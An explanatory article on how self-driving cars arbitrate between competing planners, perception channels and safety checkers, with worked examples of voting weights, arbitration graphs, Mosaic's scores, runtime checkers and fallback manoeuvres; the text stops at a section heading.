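# Arbitration between competing programs in self-driving vehicles, and why their combined behaviour is hard to predict

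## Why a self-driving car holds conflicting assessments

In a self-driving vehicle, software rather than a human driver controls steering, acceleration and braking. That software consists of several programs, and two or more of them often produce answers to the same question, such as whether the lane ahead is free. When the answers differ, another program, the arbiter, selects the answer that controls the vehicle.

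Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, simulated a car driving along a straight road while a pedestrian walks towards its lane, meaning to cross. The car runs two complete sets of driving software, each with its own world model, which is a current account of the road, the objects on it and their expected motion. One world model places the pedestrian some distance back from the road, while the other places her close to the edge and predicts that she will step out. Driving straight on is harmless if the first model is right but ends in a collision if the second is.

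The simulated arbiter made a choice every 0.1 seconds, a rate similar to that of the sensors, which typically update every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the highest speed in the tests, a car travels 2.5 metres between choices. The arbiter also has no access to the pedestrian's true position, only to the two world models' estimates of it. When the estimates differ, at least one must be wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which.

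### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Perception software finds and classifies objects in these data, and localisation software works out the vehicle's own position, usually with a stored map. Their results go into the world model. Planning software then computes a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, and controllers convert it into commands for the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. A program that does one job in this process is called a module. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word channel for a complete chain from sensing to a planned path. This chain excludes the actuators because all channels in a vehicle share them.

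Planning is itself divided into layers. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) describes a mission planner that picks the roads, a behaviour planner that picks a manoeuvre such as slowing down or stopping, and a local planner that works out a smooth trajectory for that manoeuvre. The layers work on very different timescales. *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025) gives minutes to hours for route decisions, seconds to minutes for decisions such as merging or overtaking, and milliseconds to seconds for steering and braking.

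Designers differ over where to put prediction, the estimate of what other road users will do next. Most published methods give it a separate module whose output joins the world model. Others build it into the planner, which revises its estimate of another driver's intentions as it plans. A planner trained by trial and error may contain no explicit prediction. The choice affects arbitration because an arbiter can compare only the predictions that a module outputs.

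Newer systems merge many of these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design used in the company's large driverless taxi service. One learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a second, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes from camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectories, so even this design has two programs that can differ over whether a planned path is acceptable.

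### Where the programs can disagree

Programs can disagree about what is there, about what to do, and about which command should reach the actuators.

Some disagreements about what is around the car matter much more than others. In a case from *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), camera data suggest that the vehicle ahead is a van, while lidar data suggest an SUV at about the same spot. The sensors also give inconsistent pedestrian detections near a crossing. The pedestrian disagreement matters more because it determines whether the car should brake at all, while the type of vehicle ahead hardly affects how it should brake.

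Channels that agree about the scene can still plan different actions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a car with three channels approaching a child who is crossing the street. Two channels detect the child, but only one of them plans to stop. The other plans to drive on, as does the channel that missed the child, so a simple majority vote would keep the car moving. Two different plans can also both be safe, as when one channel would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but averaging those paths would steer the car into the obstacle. Within a single channel, the behaviour planner may choose a manoeuvre that the local planner cannot carry out, because, as Ilievski and colleagues note, the behaviour planner typically solves a less constrained version of the path problem.

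Programs can still conflict over the actuators even when every plan is reasonable. If one requests braking and another requests acceleration, the vehicle can follow only one at a time. Some rule has to turn the requests into a single command, even if nobody thinks of it as an arbiter.

### Why designers accept competing programs

A self-driving car holds conflicting assessments partly because carmakers introduced functions such as cruise control, lane keeping and emergency braking one at a time, each with its own purpose. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) describes how independently developed software features interact in ways nobody anticipated. The usual remedy is to execute the most desirable feature and discard the others' actions. Interdependence between features was widespread in cars well before driverless taxis. In *Why Feature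 Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017) analysed the software design of a future vehicle and found that at least 85% of the features they examined depended on each other. The study covers one system, and dependent features do not necessarily conflict, but the developers wanted more precise specifications of how features interact.

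Specialisation is another reason. A method that suits parking may do badly at following a motorway lane or crossing a busy junction. Ilievski and colleagues similarly say of the layers of planning that ordinary procedural code is good at choosing between stopping and turning, while numerical optimisation is good at finding a smooth path. An engineer who wants the best method for each task ends up with several planners and needs something to choose among them.

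Another reason to have several channels is to protect against breakdown. Fu and colleagues report that BMW's design includes three. How much this redundancy helps depends on the kind of failure. A fault occurs when a component breaks or departs from its design, for example when a bit flips in a memory cell. A second copy of the same channel helps here, because the same bit is unlikely to flip in both. A functional insufficiency is a hazardous limitation of a component that works as designed. Fu and colleagues describe a car turning right at a T-junction whose software correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver had to take over. No component had broken, and an identical copy of the software, given the same data, would have made the same wrong prediction.

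To catch functional insufficiencies, the channels therefore need to use different algorithms, and preferably different sensors and hardware too. These differences can reveal an error, but they also make the channels disagree more often when nothing is wrong, which creates more conflicts to resolve. If the arbiter stops the car at every conflict, it reduces the car's availability, meaning how far the car can continue its journey without stopping or handing over control.

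The most recent reason is the rise of large learned models. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end model, which learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, with a parallel "classical" safety stack. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a human remains responsible. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's full autonomous stack, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that many small modules become unmaintainable and favours fewer, larger models, but it calls the company's independent validation layer "non-negotiable". That layer is itself partly learned, so the system is not simply a learned driver with a rule-based checker.

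Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky. Tesla chose an end-to-end system. It scrapped its older code after finding human values very hard to codify, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which also argues that people greatly exaggerate the contrast between the two companies.

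### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call such a vehicle unpredictable may mean any of four things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

They may mean that the outcome depends on how the parts interact. In another of Hanselaar and colleagues' simulations, a pedestrian walks in the car's lane while another vehicle drives in the adjacent lane. One channel misses the pedestrian and the other misses the vehicle, so each channel's world model contains a danger missing from the other's. With two channels, the arbiter rejected both plans and triggered its fallback, a simple emergency braking manoeuvre that would not appear in a description of either channel alone. The car slowed, let the neighbouring vehicle pass and then went round the pedestrian.

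A tiny change in the input may flip the car's choice. *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (2018) analyses a car approaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow. The car must be outside the junction when the light turns red. Suppose it is travelling at 14 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and has 3 seconds before the light turns red at a junction 15 metres wide. It needs 14² / (2 × 4) = 24.5 metres to stop. At constant speed it covers 42 metres in 3 seconds, so (ignoring the car's own length) it clears the junction if it starts no more than 27 metres away. Between 24.5 and 27 metres, stopping and driving on are both safe, so the programmer must set a threshold for choosing between them. Wherever that threshold lies in this range, two cars a centimetre apart on either side of it will make opposite choices.

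The paper shows that no deterministic program working with exact positions and speeds can solve this problem for every car. Such a program's output must vary continuously with its input, so between the inputs that produce "stop" and those that produce "go", there are some that leave the car inside the junction at red. A program that may return either answer in the overlap can guarantee safety, under suitable assumptions about the speeds, accelerations, junction width and timing. Onboard computers round their numbers, so they always return an answer, but that answer still jumps at a threshold. Arbiters also have thresholds. In the pedestrian scene, a drop of 0.1 seconds in the computed safety margin switched control from one channel to the other.

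A third meaning is that identical inputs give different runs. Modules usually run in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary with the load on the processor. A planner may read the pedestrian's position just before an update on one run and just after it on the next. To get repeatable results from two open-source driving systems, the testers in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) forced Autoware to run its modules in strict synchrony and switched off multithreading in Apollo. They acknowledge that the restricted Autoware shows one possible behaviour of the system, so a repeatable test of this kind samples one ordering out of many. Overload has a similar effect. Fu and colleagues found that their graphics processor could drop a video frame when it ran short of power, leaving one or more objects undetected. The test equipment can also add variation,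 so a difference between two simulated runs may not come from the car. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) examines how far simulated road users stray from their paths when testers repeat the same T-junction scenario.

Finally, a learned component may have no complete specification, meaning a written statement of what it must do and under which assumptions. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. Waymo's image-interpreting model can contribute a signal that prompts the self-driving car to turn around or take another route. Training on large amounts of data produced that response, and no engineer wrote down every other sight that should trigger it. Engineers can run the model on as many scenes as they like and record the results, but no document gives the correct output for the scenes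 they have not tried.

### What the component specifications leave out

The vehicle's behaviour can still be explained. The components, the arbiter, the order in which the programs run, any random draws and the situation on the road together determine a single outcome. That outcome is hard to predict because specifications describe components one at a time, and some of the facts that determine it do not belong to any single component.

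The specifications of two detectors do not determine how often both fail at once. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, exactly as their specification allows. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian about once in a million cases. If they miss the same half-hidden pedestrians, the rate is once in a thousand, and if their misses never overlap, it is zero. Hanselaar and colleagues knew of no method for assessing how different two channels are, or how far their undiscovered insufficiencies overlap, so designers could not look up the rate of shared misses, which is the figure that matters most here.

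The car's behaviour also depends on its state when a component takes over. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls a braking policy determinate if braking over one long distance leaves the car at the same speed as braking over the same distance in two consecutive stages. Constant braking passes this test, but a program that brakes at 4 metres per second squared when it starts above 10 metres per second, and at 2 otherwise, would fail. Starting at 14 metres per second and running without interruption, it would stop the car in 24.5 metres. If an arbiter briefly handed control to another program and restarted this one when the car had slowed to 10, the remaining stop would take 25 metres on top of the 12 already covered, or 37 in all, even though the program followed its rule both times. A specification that gave stopping distances for uninterrupted braking would be accurate but would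 mislead anyone using it to predict the car's behaviour.

Each choice also changes the inputs to the next one. Once the arbiter selects a trajectory, the vehicle moves, other road users respond, and the sensors take their next readings from a different place. If two runs differ in one selection, every channel can soon be receiving different data, including the channels that were not in control. This raises the questions of which facts about the combination an engineer needs, beyond the component specifications, to predict what the vehicle will do, and how many of those facts anyone can establish before it carries passengers.

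## Choosing among manoeuvres inside one planner

The competing programs inside a single planner usually share one world model. They use the same estimate of where a pedestrian is, for example, and differ only in which manoeuvre they propose, so the arbiter has to choose one of the proposals. Engineers have built such arbiters since the 1980s, at first for slow indoor robots, and some recent ones choose between hand-written and learned planners. The designs differ mainly in how they rank the options, and the ranking often depends on a number or rule that is not part of any one module.

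### Layers, votes and vetoes

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT. Most robots of the time ran a sequence of programs, from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and could not move until every program worked. Brooks built his robot's control system in layers instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things and works by itself. Level 1 adds wandering, and level 2 adds heading for distant places that look reachable. He debugged each layer and left it unaltered when he added the next.

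Arbitration here is a fixed priority built into the wiring. A higher layer takes control through two kinds of connection. One suppresses a lower module's input, replacing the normal signal with the higher layer's own, and the other inhibits a module's output, blocking it for a set time. The lower layer keeps running throughout, and its commands take effect again if the higher layer produces nothing in time.

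One level 1 module, Avoid, combines commands instead of choosing between them. It treats each obstacle as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the desired heading as an attractive force. It adds these forces and steers in the direction of the sum, unless the sum is negligible. When a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall nearly cancelled. Avoid issued no heading and the robot stood still, although every module had followed its rule. Another module eventually detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal.

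Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, used votes to take several goals into account without averaging commands. DAMN stands for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, and it steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab test vehicles. Each module gives every possible steering command a vote between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly in favour). The arbiter then computes a total for each command c and selects the command with the highest total:

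V(c) = w₁v₁(c) + w₂v₂(c) + … + wₙvₙ(c)

Here vᵢ(c) is module i's vote on command c, and wᵢ is the weight of that module. The weights add up to 1.

Summing votes differs from averaging commands because each module scores every option, including those it doesn't rank highest. Averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right would steer the car into it. With voting, each module's vote against going straight counts in the total, so the arbiter can reject that option.

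The result still depends on the weights. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a straight road, and the planner has one module for avoiding obstacles, with weight w, and another for following the road, with weight 1 − w.

| | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance votes | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Road following votes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
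| Total at w = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Total at w = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

The car makes a soft turn around the obstacle at w = 0.30 but drives straight into it at w = 0.25, although neither module has changed and the avoidance module still gives straight ahead its lowest possible vote. A soft turn scores 0.5 − 0.1w and straight ahead scores 1 − 2w, so the choice flips at w = 0.5/1.9, or about 0.26. Above about 0.45, a hard turn scores highest.

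A new module can have the same effect as a new weight. Starting from weights of 0.30 and 0.70, suppose a programmer adds a third module with a weight of 0.10 to prevent needless turns. It votes 1 for straight ahead and 0 for everything else. The total for straight ahead rises from 0.40 to 0.50, while the soft turns stay at 0.47, so the car again hits the obstacle. (Scaling the three weights back to a sum of 1 shrinks all the totals in proportion and leaves the order as it was.)

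DAMN's users found it fairly insensitive to the weights. The vehicle reached its goals without hitting anything when obstacle avoidance was weighted at 0.75 and goal seeking at 0.25, and again at 0.9 and 0.1. Both settings give avoidance most of the weight, so these results are little help in predicting how the system behaves near the point where goal seeking begins to outweigh avoidance.

In the example, left and right also tie at every weight. Another rule has to break the tie, and even an arbitrary one, such as "take the first option in the list", would decide which side of the obstacle the car passes. If sensor noise breaks the tie instead, the preferred side can change from one cycle to the next. DAMN included a module that voted against reversing the current turn, and many later arbiters use hysteresis, which means a new option must beat the current one by a set margin to replace it.

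If modules can veto the worst options, rejecting those options no longer depends on the weights. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Situational Awareness Planner Implementing Effective Navigation in Traffic* describes SAPIENT, a planner with a separate module for each relevant thing in traffic, such as a nearby vehicle or an upcoming exit. The module for a vehicle is responsible for preventing a collision with it, while the module for an exit recommends manoeuvres that bring the car closer to the exit. Both can vote on manoeuvres or veto them. In the example above, the soft turns would win at w = 0.25 if a module vetoed straight ahead. However, one false detection can rule out the best manoeuvre, and the arbiter needs a fallback if every option is vetoed.

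The institute says this loose coupling avoids the complex interactions of traditional designs and makes new modules easy to add. That is plausible for the code, since a programmer can add a module without rewriting the others, but the planner's choice of manoeuvre still depends on all the modules together.

### Arbitration graphs

Voting works well for steering angles because the car can revise them many times a second. A lane change takes several seconds, and the car shouldn't abandon it halfway because another option briefly scores better. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) adapts arbitration graphs, a method from robot soccer, to manoeuvres of this length.

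Each module in the graph handles one manoeuvre and has an invocation condition, a commitment condition and a command. The invocation condition is true if the manoeuvre can start now. For a lane change, this requires a reachable neighbouring lane with a large enough gap, in both distance and time, to the vehicles ahead and behind. The commitment condition is true if a manoeuvre already under way can continue. For a lane change, it stays true until the whole car is in the new lane, or in the old lane again if the gap closes and the car turns back. The command is the module's output, usually a corridor for the local planner to find a path in.

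The arbiter first discards every module that can neither start nor continue. It then selects one of the rest by one of four methods:

- **Priority:** it takes the highest applicable option on a fixed list.
- **Sequence:** it runs the options in a fixed order. To merge into dense traffic, for example, the car approaches a gap, signals and then moves over.
- **Random:** it draws an option according to set probabilities.
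- **Cost:** it takes the option with the lowest estimated cost, with hysteresis to prevent rapid switching.

An arbiter can be one of the options of a higher arbiter, so designers can nest these methods. In Orzechowski and colleagues' full design, the top arbiter ranks its options by priority. Last-resort collision avoidance comes first, followed by parking, crossing an intersection, urban driving, motorway driving and, if nothing else applies, a safe stop. The urban driving option is a cost-based arbiter that chooses between keeping the lane, changing it and merging.

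In one experiment, the cost of an urban manoeuvre was J = −v + 10n, plus 5 if the manoeuvre was a lane change. Here v is the expected average speed in kilometres per hour and n is the number of lane changes the route will require afterwards. At one point the car was in the left lane and the route was about to turn right. Keeping the lane would give 74 metres of usable road, an expected speed of 25.0 and one lane change still to make, for a cost of −25.0 + 10 = −15.0. Moving right would give 243 metres and an expected speed of 33.4, for a cost of −33.4 + 5 = −28.4. The car moved right because that manoeuvre had the lower cost.

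Orzechowski and colleagues ran a simplified version of the graph on a simulated 5.7-kilometre route through Karlsruhe with 12 intersections and a roundabout. The car completed the route in 9 minutes 40 seconds. Just after a right turn, it changed lanes twice in a row to reach an exit lane, although nobody had programmed a double lane change. It did this because the cost formula adds a penalty for every lane change the route still requires.

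The paper counts this as an advantage, and it was one on that road. It also warns designers to use cost-based arbiters rarely and to keep the costs simple. The modules' cost estimates must be comparable, which makes the modules depend on each other again, and a cost with many components makes the selection hard to understand. A cost-based arbiter produced the unplanned double lane change.

In the 2020 design, the arbiter could also select a dangerous manoeuvre if a module's invocation condition was too optimistic. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) therefore adds a check on each module's output. The arbiter sorts the applicable options as before, requests a command from the best one and passes that command to a verifier. If the command fails verification, the arbiter moves on to the next option. Fallback layers rank below the normal manoeuvres. They continue the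 last planned trajectory, switch to a precomputed fail-safe trajectory or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop. The emergency stop needs no verification, so it has to be simple and reliable.

To test this, Spieker and colleagues made the invocation condition for a left lane change too permissive. In the simulation, another vehicle was approaching fast from behind in the target lane. Without verification, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds. With verification, the arbiter rejected the lane change because the car's fail-safe trajectory overlapped with the area the other vehicle could reach in the worst case. The car stayed in its lane and slowed until the other vehicle had passed.

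This was a single scene, built by hand to provoke the error that the verifier catches. According to the paper, the system's safety now depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions. If the other vehicle can accelerate harder than the worst-case prediction allows, a command can pass the check and still lead to a collision.

### A learned and a rule-based planner under one arbiter

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses an arbitration graph to combine two complete planners. One is an extended version of FlowDrive, a neural network that generates trajectories. The other, PDM-Closed, follows hand-written rules. It generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three sideways positions in the lane, simulates them, and proposes the best one.

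Each planner originally had its own check, which triggered emergency braking if it predicted an at-fault collision within 2 seconds. Mosaic moves this check into the arbiter. If one planner's trajectory fails, the arbiter can use the other's instead of braking. The car makes an emergency stop only if both fail.

When both trajectories pass, the arbiter gives each one a score between 0 and 1 and takes the higher:

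Score = collision × road × direction × progress gate × performance

The first three factors measure safety. The collision factor falls as the car's outline overlaps more with another object, the road factor is the share of the path inside the drivable area, and the direction factor falls the farther the car drives against traffic. The progress gate penalises trajectories that barely move. It equals 1 once the car covers at least a fifth of the distance expected at its current speed. Performance is a weighted average of comfort (weight 2), progress (weight 5) and time to collision (weight 7).

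Because the paper gives the weights, readers can calculate when the planner's choice would change. Suppose two trajectories have full marks for everything except comfort and progress. The first scores 0.5 for comfort and 1 for progress, which gives (1 + 5 + 7)/14 = 0.929. The second scores 1 for comfort and 0.84 for progress, which gives (2 + 4.2 + 7)/14 = 0.943, and wins. If an engineer lowered the comfort weight from 2 to 1.5, the scores would be 0.944 and 0.941, and the first trajectory would win.

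A safety factor rules out a risky trajectory only when the factor is zero, although the paper describes the factors as a gate that ensures the arbiter never prefers such a trajectory. A trajectory that runs outside the drivable area for 5% of its length loses 5% of its score. With a performance of 0.95, it would score 0.90 and beat a trajectory that stays inside the area with a performance of 0.88.

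The tests used nuPlan, a benchmark that replays real traffic in simulation while the planner controls the car. The validation set contains 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. Mosaic scored 95.48 out of 100 when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 93.98 when they reacted to the car. Extended FlowDrive alone scored 94.81 and 92.96, and PDM-Closed scored 92.84 and 92.12. Mosaic's lead was larger on interPlan, a set of difficult, highly interactive scenes, where it scored 54.30, compared with 44.05 for Extended FlowDrive and 41.23 for PDM-Closed. Le Large and colleagues also removed parts of Mosaic to measure what each contributed in reactive traffic.

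| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Time steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners with the check | 93.98 | 14 | 20 | 0.08% |
| Both planners without the check | 92.82 | 35 | 38 | none |
| Learned planner with the check | 92.96 | 18 | 30 | 0.29% |
| Rule-based planner with the check | 92.15 | 17 | 33 | 0.30% |

The paper's headline result is that Mosaic had 14 collisions, 30% fewer than the 20 that each original planner had. Part of that reduction comes from Mosaic's harder emergency stop, which brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4.05. With the same check and the same stop, the rule-based planner alone had 17 collisions. Adding the second planner therefore prevented about three more in 1,118 scenarios, which is a small number to draw conclusions from. The check made a much bigger difference, since the pair had 35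 collisions without it.

The emergency-braking figures show that the two planners tend to fail in the same time steps. The learned planner failed the check in 0.29% of steps and the rule-based planner in 0.30%. If these failures were independent, both planners would have failed together in about 1.5 of the 166,806 steps tested. They failed together in 141, nearly a hundred times as many. There may have been no safe trajectory for any planner in some of those steps, so the overlap doesn't prove that the planners share a flaw. As with the two pedestrian detectors, the joint failure rate can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

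Ties mattered more in Mosaic than in the voting example. The rule-based planner scored higher in 28.8% of time steps and the learned planner in 18.7%. They tied in the other 52.5%, and a design rule gives ties to the learned planner. Its trajectory was therefore chosen 71.2% of the time, even though it scored higher less often. If ties had gone to the rule-based planner and the scores had stayed the same, that planner would have been chosen 81.3% of the time. The ablation tests did not include this opposite rule, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

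### Simulating ahead or taking the most cautious option

The arbiters described so far mostly assume that other vehicles will move the same way whatever the car does. In a merge, however, another driver may slow down because the car pulls out. The arbiter in *MPDM* (multipolicy decision-making), by Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues, accounts for such reactions. A policy here is a program for one driving behaviour, such as keeping the lane or changing to the left lane. For each applicable policy, the arbiter simulates the next 10 seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds, including the responses of nearby vehicles, and scores the outcome. The score combines distance to the goal, a preference for the right-hand lane, how sharply the car turns, and a small fixed penalty for each policy that breaks ties.

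On a closed test track, the self-driving car used this method to overtake a slower, human-driven vehicle in 14 trials. In a simulated merge, the arbiter predicted that another car in the target lane would brake to make room, so the self-driving car pulled out into a gap that was still too small. When the arbiter did not predict how other vehicles would react, the self-driving car waited for two vehicles to pass.

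The merge worked as predicted partly because the simulated drivers followed exactly the rules the arbiter used to predict them. Cunningham and colleagues also assumed that the arbiter could easily infer which policy each other vehicle was following. On the track, the predicted positions were off from the start because the vehicles had moved during the computation, but the errors were small enough for the car to complete its overtakes. The arbiter re-evaluates the policies only about once a second, which is too slow for a sudden hazard, so every policy has to be safe by itself between decisions.

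A policy's score depends on which other policies are being considered, because the arbiter rescales each measure across all of them and gives less weight to measures that hardly vary. Adding a third policy can therefore change the weights and, in principle, reverse the order of the first two, even if the third is never chosen.

A simpler approach is to rank the manoeuvres by caution and always take the most cautious candidate. Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2024) at the University of Waterloo did this in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving*. Their planner uses if-then rules, such as "if the car is approaching an intersection and the road has a stop line, decelerate to a halt at the stop line". Every rule whose conditions hold proposes one of seven manoeuvres, which include an emergency stop, yielding, following the vehicle ahead and holding a target speed. The arbiter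 keeps only the proposals for the most cautious manoeuvre. A second layer of rules settles details such as whether to stop at the stop line or at the end of the lane.

Unlike weighted votes, this ranking guarantees that adding a rule to the first layer never makes the manoeuvre chosen for a given scene less conservative. An engineer can therefore add a rule for cyclists without checking whether it will outvote a rule for pedestrians.

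The guarantee doesn't cover the details. One second-layer rule makes the car stop at the end of the lane only if no first-layer rule has mentioned the stop line, so a new rule about stop lines can disable it. Conservative manoeuvres are also not always safe. Stopping for a false detection can expose the car to traffic from behind, and the ranking doesn't allow other considerations to outweigh the decision to stop.

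Bouchard and colleagues drove their test vehicle for 110 kilometres in a busy urban area and report 98% autonomy, with up to 300 decisions a second. They compare the autonomy figure with a similar one for a well-known learned system, but acknowledge that the tasks and driving conditions differ too much for a rigorous comparison. The test shows that the method is practical, but it is far too short to measure how often rare hazards would make it fail.

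### What a decision trace can predict

The arbitration-graph papers and the Waterloo team all present explainability as an advantage of their designs. An engineer can see which options the arbiter considered, which it rejected, and which score or rule decided the outcome. This helps after an incident. If a car running Mosaic brakes hard, the engineer can see from the log whether both trajectories failed the check, and can recompute the decision from the recorded proposals.

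The log shows why the arbiter selected a trajectory, but not how the learned planner produced it. If the planner proposes an odd swerve that scores well, the log will show a high score and a correct choice. Predicting whether the planner will propose the same swerve in a similar scene requires knowledge of its neural network, which the arbiter treats as a black box.

How well a trace predicts the next choice depends on the inputs to the ranking. In the Karlsruhe simulation, the costs came largely from the map and the route, so an engineer with both could have predicted the double lane change. Where the ranking depends on moving objects, the gap between the top two options is more informative than the name of the winner. In the voting example at w = 0.30, the soft turn beats straight ahead by 0.07. If the avoidance module's vote on straight ahead rose from −1 to −0.75, perhaps because it placed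 the obstacle slightly further away, straight ahead would win by 0.475 to 0.47. A log that recorded only "soft left" would not show how close the two options were. An engineer would also need the arbiter's memory, such as which manoeuvre is under way and whether its commitment condition still holds, because the same scene can lead to different choices depending on what happened before.

Predictions become harder over several steps. An engineer can rerun a log with a new weight only until the first choice that differs, because the recorded proposals no longer apply after that. In the 15 Mosaic test scenarios where the car followed a leading vehicle, the learned planner scored 95.10 and the rule-based planner 94.52 when each drove alone with the same check. Mosaic, which chose the higher-scoring trajectory at every step, scored 92.74. Fifteen scenarios are too few to establish a general weakness,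 but they show that choosing the best available trajectory at each step, by the arbiter's own measure, can produce a worse drive than either planner alone.

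## A driver program checked by a second program

In the Mosaic tests, checking each trajectory prevented far more collisions than adding a second planner did. Many designs rely mainly on such a check. One program plans the driving, and a second, the checker, approves or rejects its trajectories. If the checker rejects a trajectory, control passes to a fallback, often a simple planner that stops the car.

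This design appeals to engineers because a program that checks whether a proposed path would hit anything is usually much smaller than one that drives through a city. They can therefore put their most careful work into the checker and the fallback, and under suitable assumptions they can prove that the two protect the car from a driver program they don't trust. They still can't predict the car's behaviour from those two parts alone, because the driver program determines when and where the fallback takes over.

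The switch can be a separate program. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* presents a scheme by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that has a primary driving system, a monitoring system, a fallback system and a decision system. The decision system is the arbiter and acts on the monitor's verdict. Such an arbiter can be very small, which helps because every command passes through it. Its specification also has to cover the case where the monitor sends no verdict. If the arbiter treats a missing verdict as approval, a monitor crash leaves the car unprotected, but if it treats it as rejection, the same crash stops a car that was driving safely.

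### What the checker tests and what follows a rejection

A checker typically receives the proposed trajectory, the car's position and speed, a map, and a list of nearby objects with their predicted motion. *SafetyNet* (2021) combined a learned planner with a rule-based checker that takes these inputs. The checker mainly rejected trajectories that left the drivable surface, touched the predicted path of another road user, left too small a gap to other vehicles, required steering too abrupt for the car to perform, or hit a fixed obstacle.

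In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. It also made the car drive more conservatively, which increased passive behaviour by 29.5%. An engineer who knew only the learned planner would therefore have misjudged both the car's ordinary driving and its behaviour in emergencies.

A checker can catch only the kinds of error it tests for. For example, staying in the left lane may be safe at every moment and still make the car miss its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulated motorway experiments in which conventional monitors of immediate safety did not detect faults injected into the mission commands. The paper proposes a monitor that also predicts where a command will lead and rejects it if the mission would become impossible. With this monitor, the car completed more missions,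 but only when the fallback could find a way to recover.

After a rejection, the car needs a fallback. Spieker and colleagues' arbiter works down a list of them that ends with an emergency stop. The general aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop on the road shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the task as reaching such a condition within a finite time while staying safe on the way. Which conditions qualify depends on what has failed. For example, a car that can no longer steer can't reach the shoulder.

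In *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023) worked out an emergency manoeuvre for a car whose power steering fails in a line of three automated vehicles. Their monitor looks for faults in the vehicle instead of testing trajectories. After a severe fault, a safety channel takes over both steering and speed and heads for the shoulder. If the shoulder is long enough, the car leaves its lane before braking, which disturbs the traffic behind it less. If not, it starts braking in the lane. The controller brakes at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so a car that leaves the lane at 25 metres per second needs about 25² / (2 × 3.5) = 89 metres of shoulder to stop.

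Lodder and colleagues assumed a straight road and left avoiding other traffic to future work. On a real road, a fallback that changes lanes needs data on what is in the next lane, and that data may have to come from the same faulty world model that the driver program used.

### Sharing a world model or building a second one

If the checker uses the driver program's world model, it can catch planning errors but not perception errors. Suppose the world model omits a pedestrian and the driver program plans a path through her position. The checker compares the path with every object in the model, finds no overlap and approves it. The car then hits the pedestrian even though both programs have met their specifications.

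A checker with its own perception software can catch this error, though it needs more computing power. The second perception system helps less if the fallback can't use its results. Hanselaar and colleagues simulated one design in which the checker has no planner of its own, and they point out that it can't plan a route around an object that the driver program has missed. It can brake for a pedestrian walking in the lane, but the car then stays behind her and never reaches its destination.

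Another option is *Certified Control*, a design from MIT in which the driver program must supply evidence that its action is safe, and a small monitor checks that evidence without doing the full perception task itself. The researchers applied it to detecting obstacles with lidar and following lanes with a camera, in simulation and on a physical racecar. The monitor no longer has to rely on an unchecked account of the road from the driver program, but it will reject a safe action if the driver program can't produce evidence for it.

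### A rule for following another car

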